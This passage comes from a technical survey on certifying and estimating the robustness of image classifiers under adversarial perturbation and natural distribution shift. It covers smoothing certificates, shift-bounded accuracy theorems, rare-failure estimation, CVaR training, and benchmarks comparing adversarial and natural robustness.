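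*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attacker who tries random brightness changes of up to 40% can cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. To defend against this, the paper smooths over the brightness setting instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image with randomly chosen brightness, and its certified radius is a distance between brightness settings. This works directly when two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind, as with brightening. Rotation is harder because it requires filling in values between pixels, which introduces small errors that the proof must also bound. *TSS* still certifies 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

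A certificate of this kind covers only the transformations that its designers named, and combining them lowers certified accuracy. In *General Lipschitz* (2023), certified accuracy was 62% for joint changes of contrast and brightness, but 6% when the image could also shift horizontally and vertically, even though the contrast and brightness ranges were narrower. Accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy when a certificate is valid, so only the size of the gap between them indicates how tight the bounds are. *GSmooth* (2022), which certifies a further set of transformations, reports that accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy and cites this as a sign that its bounds are tight.

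A second limitation applies inside the ball as well. A certificate proves that the prediction is constant, but a constant prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing certifies all its predictions, although most of them are wrong. An adversarial example can receive a certificate too. They conclude that the only reliable information a user currently gets is the absence of a certificate. This seems too strong for pictures from the same source as the test set, since certified accuracy on labelled pictures limits how often an attacker can succeed on new ones. The warning is fair for shifted data, because if fog makes a model consistently misread a 30 as an 80, the 80 may come with a large certified radius.

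### Accuracy bounds for a shifted distribution

Some certificates bound the accuracy on a whole distribution instead of protecting one prediction at a time. Adversarial error already does this for shifts that move every picture by at most ε. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, limit only the average movement, known as the Wasserstein-1 distance, so a few pictures may move far if the rest hardly move. Their model randomises each input once before classifying it. If the average movement from P to Q is at most ε, they prove that

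accuracy on Q ≥ accuracy on P − ψ(ε)

The function ψ bounds the total variation distance between the randomised versions of two pictures, given the distance between the pictures. For Gaussian noise, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. If a picture and its shifted version are a distance d apart, the model's chance of being right can differ by at most ψ(d) between them. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem, because ψ is concave and so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ evaluated at the average distance.

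The distance can also be measured in quantities other than pixel values. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by 2 raised to a separate setting for each colour, then rescale the picture so that its largest value is 1. The distance between two pictures is the smallest L2 norm of any settings that turn one into the other. Multiplying all red values by 1.53, for example, gives a distance of 0.5. The settings with the smallest norm are about 0.41, −0.20 and −0.20, because after rescaling, dimming green and blue has the same effect as brightening red. If σ = 1 and the average distance is 0.5, then ψ = 0.197, and a randomised model with 85% accuracy would keep at least 65%. Measured in pixels, the same change could be far outside any L2 ball that smoothing can certify.

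The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 110-layer network, with shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was close to what a noise-trained network achieved under random changes. One variant shows the model a single colour channel picked at random. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because rescaling cancels any multiplication of a single channel. The theorem also covers attacks if the distance is the ordinary L2 distance between pictures. The limit on the attacker's changes is then an average across pictures, so the attacker can leave the hardest pictures alone and change others more.

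The same theorem therefore covers natural and adversarial changes, but its definition of distance excludes many natural ones. The distance between two pictures is infinite if no colour setting turns one into the other. It is also infinite if their labels differ, so the theorem gives no bound when the mix of labels changes. Kumar and colleagues leave changes in weather and user preferences to future work.

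Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a distance that does allow the mix to change. The Hellinger distance H compares the densities p and q of the two distributions:

H(P, Q)² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)²

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If e is the error rate on P, and H(P, Q) is at most ρ, then

R(Q) ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

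as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The bound requires no knowledge of the network beyond its error rate. In the earlier example, where the share of roadworks warnings rises from 5% to 40%, the distance is 0.32. With e = 2.9%, the bound is 34.7%, slightly better than the 37.9% from total variation but still far above the true error of 9.2%. It has to cover every distribution at that distance, including ones that put the extra weight on exactly the signs the reader gets wrong.

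Weber and colleagues computed such bounds for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and two collections of text. They also generated 100,000 random label mixes for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed clearly below the bounds. The gap nearly disappeared on coloured MNIST digits. In the training data, low digits are green and high digits are red, so the model learns the colours instead of the shapes. In the test data, the colours are swapped. If a share s of the digits has swapped colours and the model makes no errors on the rest, the formula gives a bound of exactly s, which is also the error of a model that looks only at colour. The bound is accurate here because the shift is a worst case for this model.

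### Who supplies the shift budget

Both theorems require the person deploying the model to supply a shift budget, the ε or ρ that the shift must not exceed. Under label shift, anyone who knows the old and new label shares can calculate the Hellinger distance. But they can also calculate the true error of 9.2% directly, so the bound is of little use when its budget is easy to measure.

Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance could in principle be estimated from unlabelled pictures, but Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely an open problem. Like total variation, the distance can also reach 1 when a new camera alters every picture slightly, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A colour budget is easier to obtain, since a manufacturer could photograph the same signs with the old and new cameras and measure the difference in tint. But those photographs could also be used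 to test the model directly, so the guarantee is mainly useful for forecasting error on cameras that nobody has tried yet, for which the budget must be guessed.

Recent theory often takes the budget as given. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026), for instance, models deployment as a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around a reference distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces part of the assumption with a test that compares the moments of the new inputs (averages of their powers and products) to those of a reference distribution. If the moments match, a standard inequality limits how many new inputs can lie far out, where the polynomial that approximates the network in the proof is inaccurate.

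Even a well-measured distance between training and test data may poorly predict how much robustness is lost. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on three of four picture styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and certified them on the fourth. They used FID, a common distance between image collections, to measure how different the styles look. Photographs were furthest from the other styles, yet the average certified radius against scaling and translation was larger on photographs than on the styles used in training. A budget based on visual distance would have allowed for the most damage on photographs, although that shift was the easiest.

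### Certified models on corrupted and unfamiliar data

The smoothing theorem makes no assumption about where a picture comes from, so a radius computed for a foggy picture is as valid as one for a clear picture. But fog can make the radius smaller, or the label wrong. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, captured both effects with the average certified radius, counting a misclassified picture as zero. They tested smoothed classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The average radius held up much better under noise and pixelation than under fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, where it fell by as much as 54% at the highest severity. Other robust networks stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures were still readable. Smoothed classifiers train on noise that varies from pixel to pixel, and they were weak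 against changes that vary slowly across a picture. Training on a wider range of such patterns recovered part of the lost radius.

Alhamoud and colleagues found a smaller effect for new picture styles, where the average radius against pixel changes fell by only about 6%. For tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, the drop in certified accuracy was four times as large. They conclude that robustness carries over to unseen domains, but their results for accuracy under attack are less uniform. For adversarially trained networks and ε = 2/255, accuracy under attack fell from 76.0% to 56.7% on new picture styles and from 83.3% to 61.0% at the new hospital. The drop was much larger than these two results would suggest on wildlife photographs from new locations, where accuracy under attack fell from 52.9% to 4.0% and accuracy without an attack fell from 71.6% to 27.5%.

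Certified training also affects a network's accuracy under non-adversarial corruptions. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, which contains 15 corruptions that were not used in training. Certified training generally helped compared with standard training, but both certified and adversarial training failed on the brightness corruption. About 94% of test digits are proven to be classified correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, so a large loss of accuracy must come from pixels that changed by more than that. Certified training did well on a corruption that reduces digits to their edges, while adversarial training did better on one that adds a stripe. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corruptions, so a developer cannot use certified accuracy to choose the best network for them.

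In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) try to reduce the computation needed for ordinary smoothing, which they put at about 2,000 runs of the network per picture. They replace the certification step with a quick check that needs one run, plus 50 to choose the label. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the quick check approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for the full method. It can approve a picture whose label an attacker has changed, but they tune it on unlabelled calibration pictures so that this happens for at most 5% of future inputs on average. That limit holds only if the future pictures, before any attack, come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Under a natural shift such as unexpected fog, the 5% limit no longer applies, though a full smoothing certificate is still valid for each picture.

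## The probability of failure under random perturbation

A verifier that finds one harmful perturbation in a ball gives the same result whether such perturbations fill half the ball or a billionth of it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating that fraction instead. Their example is a network that classifies objects in a self-driving car's path. Some harmful perturbations will almost certainly exist, and a network large enough to be useful will probably be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to release the car. Webb and colleagues argue, as Zhao did later, that failures only need to be rarer than an acceptable limit. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that inputs in ordinary use come from non-adversarial sources, and that practical networks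 are unlikely to meet a worst-case standard.

The quantity to estimate is the failure probability F(x, y) defined earlier. Webb and colleagues do not recommend it for every purpose, because against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

### Counting failures

The simplest estimator is Monte Carlo sampling. The evaluator draws n perturbations r₁, …, rₙ, runs the model on each altered input and takes the fraction of wrong answers:

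estimate of F = (number of i with f(x + rᵢ) ≠ y) / n

If F is the true failure probability and n is the number of independent random runs, the estimate of F has a standard deviation of √(F(1 − F)/n), which is large compared with F when failures are rare. Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs of the model.

Often the evaluator sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is F, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when F is about 3/n, so zero failures in n trials gives a 95% upper bound on F of about 3/n. At this confidence level, it takes about 300 correct answers in a row to bound F below 1%, and about three million to bound F below one in a million. Even then, an adversarial example may lie close by, as the half-space calculation showed.

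### Estimating rare failures

Webb and colleagues reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of failure by using adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. The method needs a measure, s, of how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right label, and the model fails when s reaches zero.

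Suppose the evaluator starts with 10,000 noisy copies of a picture and the model gets all of them right. The program keeps the 1,000 copies with the highest s and takes the lowest score among them as the first level. It duplicates these survivors until there are 10,000 again, then moves each one in many small random steps, undoing any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level. The result is a fresh sample of noise from the tenth of the ball nearest to failure. The program then repeats the procedure, and each round narrows the sample by another factor of ten. If six rounds pass before the level reaches zero, and 40% of the copies are then failures, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. In general,

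F = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

where P_k is the chance of reaching level k from level k − 1.

With 1,000 steps per copy, a round takes about 10 million runs of the model. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about 120 million runs, while simple counting would need about 10¹⁴ for 10% precision. The method needs a stopping point in case there are no failures to find, so the evaluator sets a minimum probability and treats anything below it as zero.

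Webb and colleagues tested the estimator on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Simple sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million weights, which was too large for the verifiers of the time. Finding a failure proves that the property can fail, but a result of zero is only statistical evidence that it cannot, because the random steps may never reach a small, isolated pocket of errors.

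In another experiment, they tracked a digit classifier's failure probability during certified training for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. The probability also fell for noise of up to 0.2, but for noise of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data, which a certificate covering only small perturbations would not have shown.

Zhao lists 15 papers on such estimators, nearly all about image classification. Some of the newer methods use the network's gradients to find failures faster, and two replace pixel noise with changes such as rotation. Other researchers have applied the idea to prediction sets.

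### Training between the average and the worst case

Developers can also train a model to fail less often under random noise, usually by adding noise to the training pictures and minimising the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss instead. If a picture has ten equally likely perturbations, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 4, the average loss is 0.58 and the worst is 4. Robey and colleagues compare several objectives between these two.

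| Objective | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[ℓ] | 0.58 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q) | 1.31 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | (1/t) ln E[e^(tℓ)] | 1.89 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.2 | smallest u with Pr[ℓ > u] ≤ ρ | 0.10 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, ρ = 0.2 | average of the worst fraction ρ of losses | 2.50 |
| Worst case | largest ℓ | 4.00 |

Raising q or t moves the power mean or the tilted loss towards the worst case, but neither number has an obvious meaning for a developer. The power mean is also hard to compute during training, and the tilted loss has unstable gradients when t is large. The quantile has a clear meaning, since ρ is the fraction of perturbations that the developer agrees to ignore. But it is hard to optimise, and it takes no account of how bad the ignored losses are. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure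 from finance that is never below the quantile. It can be written as

CVaR = smallest value over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × E[max(ℓ − α, 0)] ]

For each image, the training program draws several random perturbations and adjusts α until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. The program then updates the weights using only the losses above α.

A classifier can be made robust with much less added error if it may fail on a few perturbations. For two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues prove that resisting all but a fixed fraction of the perturbations in an L2 ball adds an error that shrinks like 1/√d, while the error added by resisting every perturbation does not shrink. The half-space calculation explains the difference, since only a small part of a random perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

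The experiments show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, the CVaR model classified 93.77% of noisy images correctly, compared with 91.31% for standard training and 84.15% for adversarial training. Under adversarial attack, its accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained model.

Zhao proposed a different compromise, in which the attack looks for the centre of the largest region where every picture is misclassified, rather than the perturbation with the highest loss. Training on that centre should remove more of the errors around it. Zhao and other researchers have since built this method, called AT-PR.

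### Does adversarial training give probabilistic robustness for free?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. It concludes that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. It reports the following figures for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), and AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

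| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Survival, noise up to 0.03 | Survival, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Survival is the average probability that a prediction stays correct under uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues compute it only over pictures that the model classifies correctly before noise is added, reasoning that a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. As a result, the 16% of clean pictures that the adversarially trained model gets wrong do not lower its survival score.

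Multiplying survival by clean accuracy gives how often the model will be right under noise. The table lists these products for several of the benchmark's training methods, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
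| With Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

Standard training outperforms PGD training by nine percentage points in weak noise but trails it by 35 points in the strongest noise. The crossover lies somewhere between noise levels of 0.03 and 0.08, so the better model depends on how much noise the user expects.

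The product leaves out wrong answers that noise corrects. For the strongest noise, this omission cannot change the order. The standard model gets 5.15% of clean pictures wrong, so even if noise corrected all of them, its accuracy would reach only 49.8%. For the weakest noise, the omission could matter because the PGD model has more wrong answers to correct. But Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on every test picture at nearly the same noise level, and their results of 91.31% for standard training and 84.15% for PGD training are close to the products here.

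Training with Gaussian noise is the stronger alternative. Its products match or exceed those of PGD training at all four noise levels, and it needs no attack. Adding noise to the training images hardly slows training. One pass through the data took 3 seconds with uniform noise, 30 with PGD training and 160 with AT-PR. The advantage does not extend to every kind of noise, since PGD training leads 76.7% to 65.8% at the highest level of Gaussian noise.

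The comparison also changed when Zhang and colleagues tested a larger model, ViT-L, which is a pre-trained image model with 307 million weights. In the strongest uniform noise, its product was 86.7% with standard training and 85.6% with PGD training.

The phrase "for free" is therefore fair only for a developer who needs protection against attacks anyway and has already accepted the loss of clean accuracy. For such a developer, the benchmark supports the doubts about dedicated methods. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training whose attack maximises the change in the model's output probabilities, had a higher product than AT-PR at every noise level and took about a sixth of the time. Training on noise did not also protect against attacks, since the model trained with uniform noise survived weak noise 99.12% of the time but had close to zero accuracy under strong attacks.

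These figures are also more reliable as averages than for any single picture. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noise samples per picture, which is plenty for an average over 10,000 pictures. But they also report the share of pictures with a failure probability of at most 1%, and 100 samples are too few to establish that for an individual picture. A picture with a true failure probability of 2% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 draws and so passing the test.

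### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these estimates require the evaluator to choose a noise distribution, and researchers usually pick uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Real noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture, for example, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* responds by replacing the single distribution with a set of admissible ones and taking the lowest survival probability over the set:

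robustness of (x, y) = smallest value over ω in the set of Pr[ f(x + r) = y ], with r from ω

If the set contains only uniform noise, the definition reduces to ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution within the ball, including those that always pick the same perturbation, the minimum equals robustness against an adversary. Sets between these two extremes give intermediate values.

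The paper searches over mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small network takes the picture's features and true label as input and outputs the centre, spread and weight of each Gaussian. The program draws noise from the mixture on a coarse grid, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and squeezes it into the ball. The paper trains the small network to make the noise as harmful as possible, then measures survival on test pictures with fresh draws. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and noise of up to 16/255 per pixel, survival was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned noise and 0% under AutoAttack. As in the benchmark, the figures cover only pictures the model classifies correctly without noise.

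The gap of 21 points shows how much uniform noise can overstate a model's robustness, even when the limit per pixel stays the same. But 76.29% is not a reliable lower bound, because the search can miss the worst distribution in the set, and the paper's own comparisons show that it did. When the noise could depend only on the true label, survival fell to 64.88%. Noise that may depend on both the label and the picture includes this as a special case, so a perfect search would have found a value at least as low. Even noise that depended on neither lowered survival to 73.25%. The paper concludes that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative estimates, which these numbers contradict.

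It is also debatable whether noise that depends on the true label counts as natural. The noise from a camera sensor does not depend on what a sign means, so noise that is independent of the label models it better. Label-dependent noise is closer to a weak attack. No distribution in the set can represent fog or a new camera if the resulting change exceeds the per-pixel limit.

### Training against a spread of adversarial examples

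*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026) presents a training method meant to make models more robust to random noise while still using adversarial attacks. The method alters pictures by alternating random noise with gradient steps that raise the loss and keep each picture close to the original. It then weights each altered picture in proportion to e^(−β × loss), so that pictures with higher loss count for less.

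The method relies on a lower bound for probabilistic robustness. The paper writes this bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel and the bound can be derived from the loss alone. If the model misclassifies a picture, some wrong label is at least as probable as the true one. The true label then has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Since the loss is never negative, the failure probability can be no more than the average loss under noise divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.07, for example, limits the failure probability to about 10%.

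Improving this bound means lowering the average loss under noise, which ordinary training with noise already does. The practical algorithm departs from the theory by using one altered copy per picture and a very small β, such as 0.001, because a larger β would reduce the weight of hard pictures to almost nothing. With β = 0.001, pictures with losses of 0.1 and 5 receive weights that differ by only half a percent.

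For the strongest noise in the experiments, the results were as follows:

| Data and model | Survival, PGD training | Survival, new method without weights | Survival, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 79.81% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98% | 79.25% | 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 59.83% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99% | 63.98% | 67.12% |

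The new method beat PGD training in all four cases. Clean accuracy was about the same, so multiplying survival by clean accuracy would not reverse that result. In three of the cases, most of the gain came from the way the method generates altered pictures rather than from the theory's weights. Accuracy under attack was lower, falling from 45.80% to 32.53% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The comparison leaves out models trained with plain noise, which are the natural test of the theory. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, those models were among the strongest on the product of survival and clean accuracy.

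### From single inputs to a whole deployment

A failure probability describes one input, and a manufacturer needs a figure for a whole fleet. The link is an operational profile, a term from software engineering for the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in use. Zhao describes an approach that divides the possible inputs into regions, estimates how often each will occur and averages the local results:

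overall failure probability = Σ (share of inputs in the region) × (average failure probability in the region)

Suppose that tests of a sign reader give the failure probabilities in the table, and that two fleets drive in different climates.

| Condition | Failure probability | Share, dry region | Share, foggy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Rain | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Fog | 8% | 5% | 30% |
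| Overall | | 0.63% | 2.65% |

The same test results apply to both fleets, and only the shares change. The resulting estimate is a shifted error, as defined earlier, computed in advance for a stated shift. It is correct only if fog on the new roads resembles the fog in the tests and the list of conditions is complete.

In Zhao's definition, a prediction on a perturbed input passes if it matches the model's prediction for the unaltered input, so a mistake the model makes on both inputs passes too, as it does with a certificate. To get an error rate, the evaluator has to compare each prediction with the true label.

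Sampling error also carries over to the total. To show with 95% confidence that fog contributes less than 0.1 percentage points to the foggy region's failure rate, the manufacturer would need about 900 independent trials in fog without a failure, since 0.3 × 3/900 = 0.1%. Nine hundred noisy copies of one foggy photograph would not be enough, because they estimate the failure probability precisely for that photograph but reveal little about other foggy scenes. Noise is easy to generate, so the number of distinct scenes usually limits the estimate.

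Zhao points out that safety belongs to the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, so the failure rate of the sign reader is also not the failure rate of the car. The right measure for an emergency shutdown, which acts only when called on, is the probability of failure per demand, while for a controller that runs all the time it is the failure rate per hour. If a car checks its camera against a map, and each is wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000, provided their errors are independent. But at newly built roadworks, the map is out of date and the signs are unfamiliar, so the errors may well coincide. Zhao regards a rigorous method for combining such figures as an open research problem.

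## Whether adversarial accuracy predicts accuracy on natural data

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. If it also predicted accuracy on natural data from a new source, developers could avoid collecting and labelling photographs from every new camera or country. No theorem guarantees this, because adversarial error bounds error on shifted data only when the shift makes a small change to each picture. But the two accuracies might still be correlated in practice, if whatever makes a network robust to attacks also makes it robust to fog.

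### Separating robustness from accuracy

Models that are more accurate on the standard test set usually do better on new data too, so a high score on new data is not in itself a sign of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two measures to deal with this. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. They plot both for models with ordinary training and fit a curve β, so that β(a) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy a. For a model f, and for the model f′ that results from adding adversarial training or some other intervention to f,

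effective robustness: ρ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − β(acc₁(f′))

relative robustness: τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy score 64% on new photographs, and ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy score 50%. Adversarial training turns one of the 80% models into a model that scores 70% on the standard test set and 57% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is 57 − 50 = 7 points, because it does better than other models of its standard accuracy. Its relative robustness is 57 − 64 = −7 points, so a user who wants correct labels on new photographs should keep the original. If the original lies on the curve, then

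τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − [β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))]

The bracketed term is the loss caused by lower standard accuracy, here 14 points. The intervention gives a net gain only if its effective robustness is larger than that loss.

### Little transfer to new photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these, 78 were trained in the standard way, 86 had an intervention meant to make them robust, and most of the rest were trained on much more data. The conditions included natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the procedure used for the original. People do about equally well on both sets, but every model with standard training lost accuracy on the new one.

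Among the models not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to Lp attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness (the square of the correlation), and robustness to attacks accounts for less than 1%. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

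These correlations are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little between models that measurement noise can easily hide a correlation. Standard accuracy almost completely determined how well ordinary models did on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate networks, the largest effective robustness the paper lists is 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000. Even so, a developer could not have used adversarial accuracy to find a model with a real advantage on these photographs, since hardly any model had one.

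The result for corruptions may also depend on which corruptions the evaluator picks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues, which found a much stronger link between results on synthetic tests and results on natural shifts when the synthetic tests cover a broad range of changes. The guide also uses a broad range, testing 1,440 training configurations on 12 types of attack and 11 corruptions, but it includes no natural shifts, so it cannot confirm the link.

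### Video frames and artistic renditions

Adversarial training did provide effective robustness on video. Taori and colleagues used Shankar and colleagues' test, described earlier, in which a model has to be right on every similar-looking frame near a chosen one. Here acc₁ is accuracy on the chosen frame alone. Taori and colleagues also looked at ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

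| Test set | Adversarially trained models | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video) | Average | 6.7 points | −8.5 points (ResNet-50s) |
| YTBB-Robust (video) | Average | 4.9 points | −0.7 points (ResNet-50s) |
| ImageNet-R | Best single model | 22.7 points | 5.7 points |

The positive and negative figures for video are compatible because adversarial training makes a network less accurate on the chosen frame. The network loses less accuracy than expected when the neighbouring frames count too, but it starts from a lower level. If both averages covered the same models, the formula would attribute a loss of 6.7 + 8.5 = 15.2 points on the first video set, and 5.6 points on the second, to the lower accuracy on the chosen frame. On the first set, an ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the right label on every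 frame.

On ImageNet-R, the loss from adversarial training was about 17 points, but the gain was larger. This was the best case, and some models with extra training data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points without training on attacks. A plausible reason for the gain is that ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which a painting or sculpture changes, while adversarial training makes fine texture a less reliable cue.

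ImageNet-A shows a different pattern because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5%. Above that level, each extra point of standard accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues conclude that choosing images a particular model gets wrong does not necessarily produce a harder shift. They mention a similar case in Swag, a language test whose questions were filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later. A low score on such a test may therefore mean only that a model resembles the one used for filtering.

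### Why standard accuracy predicts natural shifts but not attacks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on standard and shifted data. They applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function from the half-space calculation, to both accuracies and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

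| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New locations, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New locations, networks without pre-training | 63 | 0.536 |

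Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The pattern did not hold on tissue slides from a new hospital, where networks with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. It also did not hold on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise.

Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a model with normally distributed data, in which the correlation depends on how a shift changes the spread of the data. A simple example of this kind, with two classes and two features, also covers attacks. Feature A averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. One classifier uses only the sign of feature A, and another uses only the sign of feature B. Both are right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%.

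| Change to the inputs | Classifier using A | Classifier using B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| All class averages halve | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| Attack of up to 0.1 on each feature | 97.1% | 0.0% |

Halving the averages weakens both features in proportion, so the classifiers remain as accurate as each other and their standard accuracy predicts the result. Noise and attacks have a fixed absolute size, which is tiny compared with feature A but overwhelms feature B. Standard accuracy does not show which feature a model uses, so it cannot predict accuracy under attack. Adversarial training makes a model rely more on feature A, which improves accuracy under noise but makes no difference when the averages are halved.

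The example accounts for both the straight lines and the exception for Gaussian noise. But natural shifts are more complicated than the example, and it does not prove that they weaken features in proportion.

### Adversarial accuracy on shifted data

A developer who expects attacks also needs to know whether adversarial accuracy holds up on data from a different source. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models built to resist attacks. Its 23 dataset shifts are 15 corruptions and eight natural test sets, and it attacks the shifted pictures in the same way as in training. It also uses six unfamiliar types of attack on unshifted pictures.

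| Data and attack used in training | Average fall in adversarial accuracy, shifted data | Average fall, unfamiliar attacks | Predicted ceiling, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% |

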